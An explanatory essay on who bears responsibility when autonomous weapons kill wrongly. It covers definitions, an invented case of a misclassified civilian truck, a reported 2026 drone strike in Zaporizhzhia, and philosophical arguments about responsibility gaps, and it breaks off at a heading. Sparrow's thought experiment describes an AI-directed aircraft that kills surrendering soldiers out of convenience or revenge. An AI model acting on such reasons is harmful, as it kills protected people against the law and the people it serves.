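# Responsibility for autonomous military systems: what it requires of engineers, commanders and operators

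## What does it mean to be responsible for what a weapon does on its own?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without a human operator intervening. Engineers still design and test it, officials buy it, a commander authorises its use, and an operator launches it or watches over it. Philosophers, lawyers and armed forces have argued for some two decades about which of these people should answer for the death when such a weapon kills the wrong person. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that nobody disputes that humans must keep the responsibility, since a machine cannot answer for breaches of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. How a particular person would come to bear that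 responsibility in practice has received far less attention.

Part of the difficulty is that "autonomous" and "responsible" each have several meanings, so people who seem to disagree about weapons are sometimes only using the words differently.

### Automated weapons, autonomous weapons and software that advises

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) lists it among short-range air defence systems. In automatic mode, it tracks incoming objects and fires at those whose speed and heading meet set criteria. Many people call such a weapon automated because it follows fixed rules that somebody wrote, so the crew can say beforehand what will set it off.

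The drone that flew into Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 was harder to predict. It hit a wall near a gas station and exploded, killing three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for the New York Times that its Russian operators had programmed it to fly to that gas station. Onboard software then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise. According to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of the newspaper's findings, the drone had no antenna for contact with an operator, and none of the half-dozen or so drones in its group was transmitting radio signals. Investigators also read the code on its minicomputer, which showed the kinds of object it would attack. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side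 of the war, though the chip maker Nvidia confirmed from photographs that similar drones carried its hardware.

It was probably not the first autonomous killing. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a Ukrainian attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which ten drones killed at least two soldiers. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," a Ukrainian drone maker said of the area selected for attack.

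A decision-support system only recommends targets or actions, which a person must then approve. Project Maven, the US military's programme for finding targets with AI, is a well-known example. Human approval does not by itself make the strikes any better. Shabibi (2026), writing for the monitoring group Airwars in *Maven's dawn*, examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose when the software was introduced, although this does not prove that the software caused the rise. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported on a hearing in Washington where critics feared that recommendations would come faster than people could check them.

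The line between automated and autonomous weapons is the least clear. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does not draw it. The definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) covers any weapon that, once a human has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further intervention. Such a weapon strikes when its sensor readings of heat, shape, weight or movement match a general "target profile". Landmines meet this definition, as do close-in guns like the Phalanx, even though a supervisor can cancel their attacks. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also includes weapons that an operator can override. Government experts have worked on their own characterisation in United Nations talks, but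 Tan (2026) still complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one agrees on what the term means.

It helps to ask which of a weapon's functions are autonomous, and to what degree. A drone may steer itself while its pilot chooses the target. Kramer notes that in the earlier AI-equipped drones of the Ukraine war, the software took over only for the "last mile", after a remote pilot had picked the target. The ICRC does not count such a drone as an autonomous weapon, because neither navigating nor locking on to a chosen target amounts to selecting one.

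An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about strategy, proposes three separate scales of autonomy instead of one: the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it automates. The think tank CNAS (2015) sets out a common shorthand for the command relationship. A human is "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for approval, "on the loop" if the machine proceeds but the human can stop it, and "out of the loop" if the human cannot intervene. Complexity is separate from the command relationship. A landmine is about as simple as a weapon can be, yet nobody can stop it once someone steps on it, while Maven's software is far more complex and has a human in the loop.

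Even a weapon that selects its own target does so within limits that people have set. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that relied on a human-drawn map to select its target. The ICRC observes that armed forces have so far mostly kept autonomous weapons to targets such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and under real-time supervision, so a gas station in a city falls well outside that practice.

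### Six things "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to show how easily the meaning of "responsible" shifts. In the passage quoted in *Hart on Responsibility*, the captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, got drunk every night of his last voyage, and was responsible for the loss of the ship with all aboard. The word has a different meaning each time. Hart distinguished four senses. Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six and traces several common disputes to confusion among them. The six senses below are the useful ones for weapons, though they do not match either list exactly.

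The thinnest sense of responsibility is **causing** something. A storm can be responsible for a flood in this sense, as in an example from the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), but no one blames the storm. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, imagine a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison through a laboratory. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. Most people would say that she caused their deaths but would not blame her for them.

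She also **holds a role**. Her job is to make sure that the room is properly sealed and the glass has no cracks, and she has that responsibility even when nothing breaks.

After the accident she is **answerable**, which means others may fairly demand an explanation from her. She can be answerable without being at fault, since "a fly got in my eye" might be a complete answer.

In another version of the story, she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, which makes her **blameworthy**. Lauwaert and Oimann describe a morally responsible person as someone who can rightly receive reactions such as disapproval or punishment, or praise when things go well. She would be blameworthy even if nobody punished her.

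**Legal liability** depends on the law's own rules, so it does not always match blame. Some legal systems make a firm that handles explosives pay for the damage from a blast even if it took every reasonable care, while much blameworthy conduct breaks no law.

Finally, a person can have a **duty to prevent** harm. This duty usually comes from the person's role, but not always. If an engineer discovers a dangerous fault after her contract has ended, most people would still expect her to warn someone.

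Philosophers call this last kind forward-looking responsibility, the duty to make sure that something goes well or to prevent harm. Backward-looking responsibility means answering for what has already happened, which can involve explaining it, being blamed or punished for it, or repairing the harm. The two are connected because, as Lauwaert and Oimann point out, a person who neglects the duties of a role can be blamed when the neglect comes to light. They also hold that moral responsibility always requires some causal involvement, in a broad sense that includes ordering a killing that another person carries out.

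### Control, knowledge and excuses

Blame usually requires that a person could influence the outcome (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, what might happen (the knowledge condition). Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds the same two conditions at the centre of Hart's theory and traces them back at least to Aristotle. On this view, people are responsible for their actions because they can understand the considerations relevant to them and can direct their own behaviour.

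The fly in the scientist's eye takes away her control. If instead the supplier had labelled the poison as water and she poured it down an open drain with steady hands, she would have control but lack the knowledge that it was poison.

A person can be responsible for a harm without having control at the moment it happens. Hart's captain may have been too drunk to steer when the ship sank, but he was sober when he started drinking. This matters a good deal for a weapon that nobody can recall after launch, because people must exercise any control they have over it before then.

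The knowledge condition depends largely on what a person should have known. Ignorance excuses someone who had no reasonable way of finding out, like the scientist with the mislabelled poison. It does not excuse a negligent person, who is also ignorant, or at least not paying attention, but could have found out and had a duty to try. If the label had been half torn off and the scientist had poured anyway, the fact that nobody had told her would hardly excuse her.

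Greenberg's *What Does It Say About Me?* compares how Hart and the philosopher Joseph Raz justify blaming people for something that never crossed their minds. Both appeal to a person's capacities. On Hart's account, the negligent person had the mental ability and self-control to do what the law required but did not use them. Some legal theorists remain unconvinced. Greenberg notes that their doubts mostly concern criminal punishment for negligence, though a few extend them to civil liability.

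How much a person should have known depends on their job. A visitor to a laboratory, for example, doesn't have to inspect the glassware. So we can't ask in general whether "the humans" knew what a weapon might do.

### The people along the chain

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the US Department of Defense's main directive on the subject, covers the design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and use of these weapons. Different people work at each stage, and they differ in what they can find out and what they can still change.

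| Person | When they act | What they can know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Before delivery, and at each update | Training data, known errors, conditions the design assumes | The software, its warnings, the operator's screen |
| Tester (also an engineer in the broad sense) | Before the force adopts the system, and after major changes | How it performed in the trials, and what the trials left out | The range of trials, the verdict on readiness |
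| Procurement official | At purchase | What the supplier disclosed, what the contract demands | Requirements, price, acceptance or refusal |
| Commander | Before and during an operation | The place, the enemy, the likely presence of civilians | Whether to use the system, where, for how long, against what |
| Operator | From activation to impact | What the screen shows, if a link exists | Whether to start, and sometimes whether to abort |
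| State | Throughout | Potentially everything above, if its offices share it | Law, training, budgets, investigation, compensation |

The engineers know most about how the software fails, but they finish most of their work before anyone has chosen a battlefield. The commander knows the battlefield but has to take much of the software on trust. Neither knows enough alone, so someone has to pass the information on and someone has to read it.

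This type of weapon limits what even a well-informed commander can know and choose. The ICRC writes that users do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or precisely when and where. It concludes that commanders must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active. They can do that only if they limit the area, the duration and the types of target.

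Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks people could escape blame here. He writes that the operators in the Zaporizhzhia strike "selected a target category, not a victim", and he worries that the law depends on a human intention behind each attack and that none will be found. The ICRC insists that humans always make the decision to launch and remain accountable for it. Both descriptions fit the facts. Somebody picked a gas station in a city, where people could be expected, even though nobody picked out the three people who died.

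It is also unclear where the chain of responsibility begins. The minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was an ordinary Nvidia product that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia denies selling it in Russia and says that it cannot track each device after resellers have it, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The company contributed causally to the deaths. Whether it bears any further responsibility depends on what it could have known about those resales and done to stop them.

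### The truck case

The truck case is invented, so its facts are certain. Real strikes make poor teaching examples because their facts are disputed and armies don't release their records.

A company trains a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, to recognise armoured vehicles. Most of the training images show deserts. An army buys the classifier as part of a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. A commander authorises twelve of these munitions for two hours over a 5 km by 5 km area of green farmland. One operator supervises all twelve. Whenever a munition selects a target, the operator sees a labelled picture of it on a screen and has ten seconds to abort. If the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead.

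One munition selects a civilian recovery truck, the heavy kind that tows broken-down lorries, because the classifier has mislabelled it as an armoured vehicle. The operator does not abort, and the munition destroys the truck and kills its driver.

The engineers knew that most of their training images came from deserts and that classifiers tend to make more mistakes in surroundings unlike those they were trained on. They had not measured how many more mistakes this one would make on farmland, and they did not know where the army would fight. They recorded the mix of images in a technical annex.

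The tester had run the trials on a desert range with tanks and ordinary cars, and the classifier had done well. The tester knew the trials had included no recovery trucks.

The procurement official had read a summary that gave one overall accuracy figure, but did not open the annex that came with the delivery.

The commander had a recent intelligence report of enemy armour in the box and knew that some farming families had stayed. She knew that the munition had passed its trials. Nobody had told her that the trials took place in a desert, and she had not asked.

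The operator knew nothing about the training images. His instructors had told him the system was reliable. He was watching the picture from another munition when the alert came, and several of the ten seconds had passed before he turned to it. He saw a large vehicle from above, slightly blurred and labelled "armoured vehicle".

The state's defence ministry held the annex, the trial report and the commander's plan in three different offices, and no one had read them together.

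## Why might nobody be responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistake?

Everyone in the truck case has an excuse. The engineers can point to their annex, for example, and the operator to the ten seconds he had. If all these excuses are good, nobody is to blame for the driver's death. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where someone ought to be responsible for the harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

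An autonomous weapon can also kill wrongfully without leaving a responsibility gap. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapons systems), separates easy cases from hard ones. If an engineer programs a weapon to target civilians, the weapon is the tool of a crime, and we know whom to blame. In a hard case, the weapon does harm though no human intended it or was careless. Oimann adds that people who believe in the gap claim only that no individual user, from the operator up to the political authorities, is morally responsible after the fact for what the weapon did. They can still accept that engineers have duties and that people caused the death. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, call these believers pessimists, in contrast to those who think the gap can be closed or was never a real worry.

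### Machines that nobody can predict

The term dates from 2004, when Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines upset the usual way of dividing blame between makers and users. He uses a candle to illustrate the usual way. You are at fault if you burn your house down with one, because everybody knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes. A more complicated machine has an operating manual that describes what it will do. Knowing this gives the operator control over the machine, and that control makes her responsible for it.

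His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do in the light of them.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, according to what it meets there.
3. So neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
4. So neither of them is fairly to blame when it goes wrong.
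5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. Therefore there will be more and more harms for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs each stretch of ground, records how hard it was to cross, and uses those records to steer. It falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle was acting on data it had gathered after landing. Matthias gives a similar example of a learning lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run, but could not have predicted that particular wait.

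How much control people lose depends on the technique. A programmer can read a conventional program line by line, so she is responsible for its errors. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so engineers have to infer its behaviour by feeding it test inputs. If the machine also keeps learning in use, by trial and error, the tests go out of date, and it has to make some mistakes to improve. A machine that acts far from its maker can also go wrong long before the maker hears of it. Matthias mentions the targeting systems of military missiles in this context.

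This argument is most persuasive for systems that keep learning after delivery, and nothing in the truck case requires the classifier to do so. The engineers could not interpret the network's weights, but they could have tested it on pictures of farmland and counted the errors. The company did not run this test, though nothing about neural networks prevented it.

The operator is better placed to use the argument. Matthias holds that a human cannot supervise a machine that has better information than its supervisor or works too fast. An operator with ten seconds to supervise twelve munitions might well say the same. Matthias thinks requiring an expert beside every machine would not solve the problem, because people build such machines for places where no expert is available.

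Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to stop using learning machines, and wants morality and law to find some way of dealing with the gap instead. The argument that such a gap justifies a prohibition came three years later, and it concerned weapons.

### Sparrow's case against the weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine knows that they want to surrender but kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or perhaps in revenge for other robots lost in battle. A human who did this would be charged with war crimes, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

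1. It is a condition of fighting a just war that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. The candidates are the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine.
3. The programmer cannot fairly answer for the deaths, because an autonomous machine makes choices that its programmer neither controlled nor predicted.
4. The commanding officer cannot, because her orders do not determine which targets the machine chooses.
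5. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it.
6. So nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
7. Therefore it is unethical to use such a machine in war.

Sparrow gives several reasons why a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin", and we deny their relatives an answer about who killed them and why. The rule that soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants only makes sense if it binds somebody. And if courts could never find a culprit, they could not prosecute war crimes, and armies would behave worse. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents and nobody's fault, so a weapon breaches the condition only if this is *typically* true of the deaths it causes. He thinks that anti-personnel mines already breach it.

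Sparrow gives two reasons for not holding the programmer responsible. If the manufacturer has warned buyers that the system may attack the wrong targets, whoever still sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. The engineers in the truck case could cite their annex as such a warning, but it is a weak one because it lists training images without giving an error rate for farmland. Sparrow's more important reason is that an autonomous system learns from experience and can depart from its programming. Blaming the programmer would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

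Sparrow has more difficulty showing that the commander is not responsible. He says an officer who uses a merely unpredictable weapon remains responsible for what it does, just as she would for artillery shells that land off target. She stops being responsible only when the machine really chooses its own targets, because then her orders influence what it does without determining it. Sparrow concedes that the sense in which such a machine "could" have attacked something else must stay "somewhat mysterious", since explaining it would take a theory of free will. This is a large gap in his argument, because nothing else distinguishes the robot from the artillery.

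Sparrow argues that docking the machine's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it would be punishment only if the machine suffered, and suffered in such a way that we would owe it amends if it turned out to be innocent. He expects no machine to meet that standard in the foreseeable future. If one ever did, there would be less point in sending it to war, because its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.

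A being can have too much autonomy for anyone else to be responsible for what it does, but too little to be responsible itself. Sparrow's example is the child soldier. Children make real decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but the children do not understand the morality of their actions well enough to deserve punishment. The problem remains even if the child is reliable, and a child assassin might be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. Many readers would blame the officer who sent the child, and Sparrow accepts that we could also hold officers responsible for what robots do, but we would then sometimes punish officers for what they could not control. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

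Sparrow does not expect human approval to prevent the problem for long. He predicts that battles will become too fast for human decisions, enemies will attack the communication links, and forces that need no overseer will have the advantage. Nineteen years after his paper, the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently flew with no link. Decision-support systems raise a version of the problem too. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is responsible if the computer has marked them wrongly.

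The munition in the truck case only compares images with a category. Unlike the vengeful aircraft, it has no reasons for what it does. On Sparrow's account, it is therefore like artillery, and the commander is responsible for the driver's death. The same applies to the Zaporizhzhia drone if its software only recognised a kind of object that its makers had trained it to find. Sparrow takes this view of the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote, so his argument does not condemn every weapon that selects its own target.

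### Wanting someone to punish

Suppose the driver's family receives compensation and a full account of what happened. They may still want somebody to go to prison. In 2016 Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argued that robots will often frustrate this wish:

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment for it.
2. As robots take on more tasks, they will cause more harm.
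3. So people will want to punish the robots, or else the people behind them.
4. But often neither the robots nor the people behind them will deserve it.
5. Therefore people will want retribution where nobody is a fitting target for it.

Danaher uses psychology and anthropology to support the claim that people look for culprits. All known societies punish. In experiments, people spend their own money to punish those who break a group's rules, and when they decide on a penalty they consider what the offender deserves more than deterrence. His argument that nobody will deserve punishment is much like Matthias's and Sparrow's, but he adds that even if some blame reaches the makers of a sophisticated robot, it will be slight and spread over a large team, and it will not match the gravity of the harm.

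Danaher holds that a person deserves retribution only if they intended the harm, or were reckless or grossly negligent about it. Ordinary negligence is not enough. He sets military robots aside, but his standard matters in the truck case. An inquiry might find that the commander should have asked where the trials took place. Her failure to ask looks like negligence, but hardly gross negligence, since the munition had passed. She might therefore deserve a reprimand but not the punishment the family wants. A retribution gap can exist even when someone is to blame, if their fault is not serious enough to deserve retribution.

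Danaher worries about how people will behave when they want a culprit and there is none. They may pick a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and turn to vigilantism. He recognises that someone who believes in giving people exactly what they deserve could say there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. He also sees an opportunity for reformers who want to move criminal justice away from retribution altogether, so he does not insist that anyone fill the gap. Gaps in compensation trouble him less, because insurance funds or liability without fault could cover them.

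In the truck case, the operator is the likely scapegoat. He was the last person who could have stopped the attack, and anyone can understand what he failed to do.

### Four gaps instead of one

Blame and punishment are only part of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility and argue that AI can leave a gap in each. These gaps have technical, organisational and legal causes.

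Matthias and Sparrow describe a **culpability gap**, in which people contribute to an avoidable harm but each has a legitimate excuse, so nobody deserves blame. The truck case is a doubtful example. The operator's excuse is strong, but the procurement official, who did not open the annex, and the commander, who did not ask about the trials, have weaker ones. Both could easily have found out, and it was arguably their job to do so.

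In a **moral accountability gap**, people can no longer explain their decisions to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient because opaque software produced it. Commercial secrecy can have the same effect. The truck case does produce this gap. The operator can say that he let the attack go ahead because the label read "armoured vehicle", but neither he nor the commander can say why the system chose that label. The engineers can suggest the desert images as a likely cause, but perhaps nothing more exact.

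Public officials also have a duty to explain their conduct to a body that can question and judge them, such as a parliament. A **public accountability gap** opens when they cannot. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention private contractors who could not or would not explain the failures of software that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. In the truck case, a minister questioned the next morning would have little to say, because the relevant papers are in three offices and a company holds the classifier. Somebody could close much of this gap by collecting the papers in one place.

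The **active responsibility gap** concerns forward-looking responsibility. It opens when people do not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or realise it but lack the skill or motivation to act. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the military example of soldiers who know they must use a new AI weapon lawfully but cannot, because their training is too thin or their superiors press them too hard. The truck case shows this gap most clearly. The engineers knew about the desert images and the tester knew about the missing recovery trucks, yet neither warning reached the commander. The gap existed before the launch and would have existed even if all twelve munitions had hit tanks.

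### Many hands

Those failures to pass on information could all have happened without a learning machine. Large organisations have always caused harm for which no member seems responsible. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* named this the problem of many hands in 1980. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard to hold any one responsible for the result.

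In a responsibility gap, nobody is morally responsible for a harm, so even a good investigation would not find anyone who is. This differs from cases where several people are morally responsible and it is hard to know how much responsibility each bears. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate the second problem with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes.

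Oimann, writing alone, says that even perfect knowledge of who did what might not solve the problem of many hands, since it sometimes seems unfair to blame any member of a group but still right to blame the group. Oimann also denies that responsibility is a fixed quantity divided among the people who share it, so on this view the number of people behind a weapon cannot by itself create a gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, by contrast, count many hands among the sources of the culpability gap and say that machine learning only adds new versions of it.

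Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, lends them some support. He thinks investigators give up on individuals too soon and could reject many of the usual excuses. But he also finds that in a great disaster, such as an oil spill or a financial crisis, the harm can exceed the total for which the individuals involved are to blame.

We can separate the two problems in the truck case by imagining that one person did every job. She trained the classifier on deserts, tested it without recovery trucks, bought it, and sent it over farmland where she knew families were living. Hardly anyone would accept her claim that she could not have foreseen the danger. Most of the excuses in the original case therefore depend on how the army and the company divided the knowledge between them, which is the old problem of many hands. The only things she could not know are whether a munition would make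 a mistake that afternoon and which vehicle it would hit. If machine learning creates a new kind of responsibility gap, it must come from that uncertainty.

### The premises in dispute

Whether nobody is responsible depends first on whether unpredictability removes control. Matthias infers the loss of control almost directly from unpredictability. Sparrow is more careful and excuses the commander only when the machine makes a genuine choice. The commander in the truck case could not predict which vehicles the munitions would attack, but she did decide how many there would be, where they would fly and for how long. The pessimists have to say that this is not the kind of control that matters for blame, but Lauwaert and Oimann, among others, think it can be enough.

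The pessimists also need the premise that blame requires foresight of the particular harm. Nobody could have foreseen that this munition would hit this truck, but several people could have foreseen that a classifier trained on deserts would make more mistakes among green fields. Matthias argues in a footnote about his lifts that such general knowledge does not help to settle who is responsible, since even knowing that 97% of them run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. Thompson takes the opposite view of executives, who he thinks need only have been in a position to know that mistakes of that kind were probable. Because nearly everything anyone knows about a trained classifier is statistical, Matthias's view would strengthen every excuse in the truck case, while Thompson's would remove much of the excuse available to the engineers and to anyone whose job was to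 ask about such mistakes.

Finally, Sparrow needs the premise that *an unfilled gap is itself a wrong*. Without it, he would have shown only that some deaths in war are nobody's fault, which he grants at the outset. Danaher does not rely on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and even tolerable, and they worry mainly that people who expect to escape blame take less care and that victims are less likely to receive compensation. If these consequences are all that is wrong with a gap, an army could weigh them against the lives that a more accurate weapon might save. Under Sparrow's condition, an army may not use a weapon that typically leaves victims' families with nobody to answer for the deaths, however rarely it makes a mistake.

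## Is there really a gap, and can it be closed?

Anyone who believes in a responsibility gap has to show that nobody who built or launched the weapon had enough control over what it did to deserve blame. They also have to assume that we can judge these people individually, and that having nobody to answer for a death is a wrong, not merely a misfortune. Philosophers have attacked each of these claims. Others accept the gap and want someone to fill it by agreeing beforehand to take the blame.

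Oimann argues that some critics find a responsible person too easily when they point out that designers have duties or that somebody helped to cause the harm, because the pessimists never denied either.

### Answering for a risk

Perhaps whoever knowingly launches an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking the risk. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, develops this idea with care. He grants the pessimists that a gap would be a bad thing and that responsibility requires control. He even works with a demanding definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

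1. if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
2. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a certain compound at a certain time controls the bombing, even though she fires nothing herself. If she orders the drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, she does not control which target it attacks, because in a slightly different situation the same order would have led it to bomb something else, or nothing. But she still controls whether there is any risk of a bombing. Himmelreich calls the bombing of a specific target a "particular outcome" and the wider outcome, that the drone bombs some target or none, a "probabilistic outcome".

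The commander in the truck case could not choose the truck, but she could limit the risk of a wrong strike. To use invented numbers, suppose each of her twelve munitions finds something to attack and has a 1% chance of picking the wrong thing. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. If green farmland raises the error rate to 5%, the chance becomes 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. She could have reduced either figure by sending fewer munitions, or brought it to zero by sending none.

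Himmelreich points out that three claims cannot all be true: the commander did not control this particular strike, responsibility requires control, and she is responsible for this particular strike. Some philosophers reject the first by adopting a weaker notion of control, on which she did control the strike. Others deny that responsibility requires control over the result. They may accept moral luck, the idea that how things happen to turn out can affect what we are responsible for. Or they may trace responsibility back to something the person did control, as with Hart's captain, who was sober when he started drinking. Himmelreich rejects the third claim and thinks that, strictly speaking, the commander is responsible for the risk she took.

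The driver's family might find this evasive. Himmelreich answers with the example of a killer who holds two captives and switches on a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer controls whether a captive dies, but not which one. Nobody would think better of him for leaving that choice to a machine.

But the killer, unlike the commander, wants someone to die, so Himmelreich adds a case with better intentions. The leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to an injured climber, and everyone knows the rescue is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The leader has to answer for the decision, and perhaps apologise, but may not deserve blame. That depends on what evidence the leader had and whether the leader took the risk in keeping with the duties of the job.

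Himmelreich identifies the commander as someone who must account for the deaths, but he leaves open whether she deserves blame. He also leaves open how unlikely a strike can be and still count as part of the risk she took. Whether he has answered Sparrow depends on what Sparrow's condition for a just war requires. If it requires only that someone account for the deaths, the commander meets it. But Sparrow rejected the machine as a candidate because nobody could punish it, which suggests that he wants a person who could deserve punishment.

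Lauwaert and Oimann's argument comes closer to justifying blame. They imagine a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. She had no control of the car at that moment, but they think most people would hold her responsible, because she knew the risk and chose to take it. Similarly, someone who deploys an autonomous weapon knows, or ought to know, that it may kill civilians, even if nobody can predict when or where. Lauwaert and Oimann conclude that a lack of control does not by itself create a responsibility gap, but they accept that there could still be one where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

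The comparison with the epileptic driver fits the engineers in the truck case better than the commander. The driver knows her own diagnosis, as the engineers knew about their desert images, but the commander knew only that weapons make mistakes and that some farming families had stayed. Himmelreich thinks the standard for what a person should know rises with the stakes and the person's role. By that standard, the commander must answer for the launch, and she may be to blame for not asking where the trials took place.

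His argument applies only to a commander who has a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon. If her superiors had ordered her to use the munitions and given her nothing else to fight with, part of the responsibility would shift to them.

### Partners, institutions and bridges

Sparrow excuses the commander because the machine chooses for itself. Several philosophers reply that it does no such thing.

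Nyholm (2017) accepts in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that military robots are agents of a sort, but denies that they act independently. They pursue goals that people have given them, under the authority of people who can modify them or stop using them. He compares such a robot to a child who gardens at a parent's suggestion and under the parent's supervision, even if the child does most of the digging. Nyholm therefore regards the robot and the humans as partners, with the humans in charge, and asks which of the humans bears the most responsibility.

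The parent in this example is standing in the garden and can intervene. The people who launched the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently had no way to reach it, and correcting the software for the next drone does not count as supervising this one. Robots also differ from human subordinates in that officers train their own soldiers, while the people who trained the classifier in the truck case work for a company and have perhaps never met the commander. On Nyholm's account, we should look to the commander, the operator and the engineers, who all supervised the munition in some way, but the account does not settle how much of the blame each should get.

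Robillard argues that an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent or something more like an institution, a set of decisions that people have made in advance and built into a machine. He summarises this view in *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), a post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, which studies ethics. If the weapon were a genuine agent, we would have machines with real minds, and morality would demand far more of us than it does now. If it is not, there are "no killer robots, just us", meaning that the only agents involved are people.

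Sparrow would answer that a machine could fall somewhere in between, as the child soldiers in his argument do. Robillard needs to show that no machine could occupy this middle position, though he need not argue the point for the munition in the truck case, which only compares pictures with a category. But even if he is right that it is "just us", he has not identified which of us is responsible, so his reply turns the responsibility gap back into the problem of many hands.

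In 2016 Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller proposed treating autonomous weapons as we treat bridges. Engineers must build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, and users must keep below its weight limit. If it collapses in conditions it should have withstood, the designer, builder or inspector is to blame. If it collapses because a lorry driver ignored the weight limit, the driver is to blame. But perhaps nobody is to blame if it collapses in a once-in-a-century storm that the planners deliberately left out of the standard because protection would have cost too much. For a weapon, the standard would be a tolerable rate of failure. Whoever breaches it is responsible for the deaths that follow, and any other wrongful death is an accident.

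This is the most practical of these replies, because investigators can use it to decide what to look for. In the truck case, nobody had established how often the munition would fail over farmland. The commander could have asked, but most of the blame belongs to the engineers, the tester and the procurement official, whose job was to find out the failure rate and make it known.

It matters who sets the standard of reliability. People who cross a bridge benefit from it and can usually complain to whoever runs it, whereas the farming families gain nothing from the munitions overhead and had no say in how reliable they should be. An army could also choose a standard so loose that nearly every mistake counted as an accident. We could then blame whoever chose it only if we had an independent idea of what a decent standard would be.

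Even when the standard is strict, the better everyone does their job, the larger the proportion of the remaining wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this because they regard such deaths as tragic but not as a special moral problem. Sparrow also accepts that some deaths in war are accidents, but he disagrees with them about whether an army may use a weapon whose wrongful killings are mostly nobody's fault.

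### Sharing the blame

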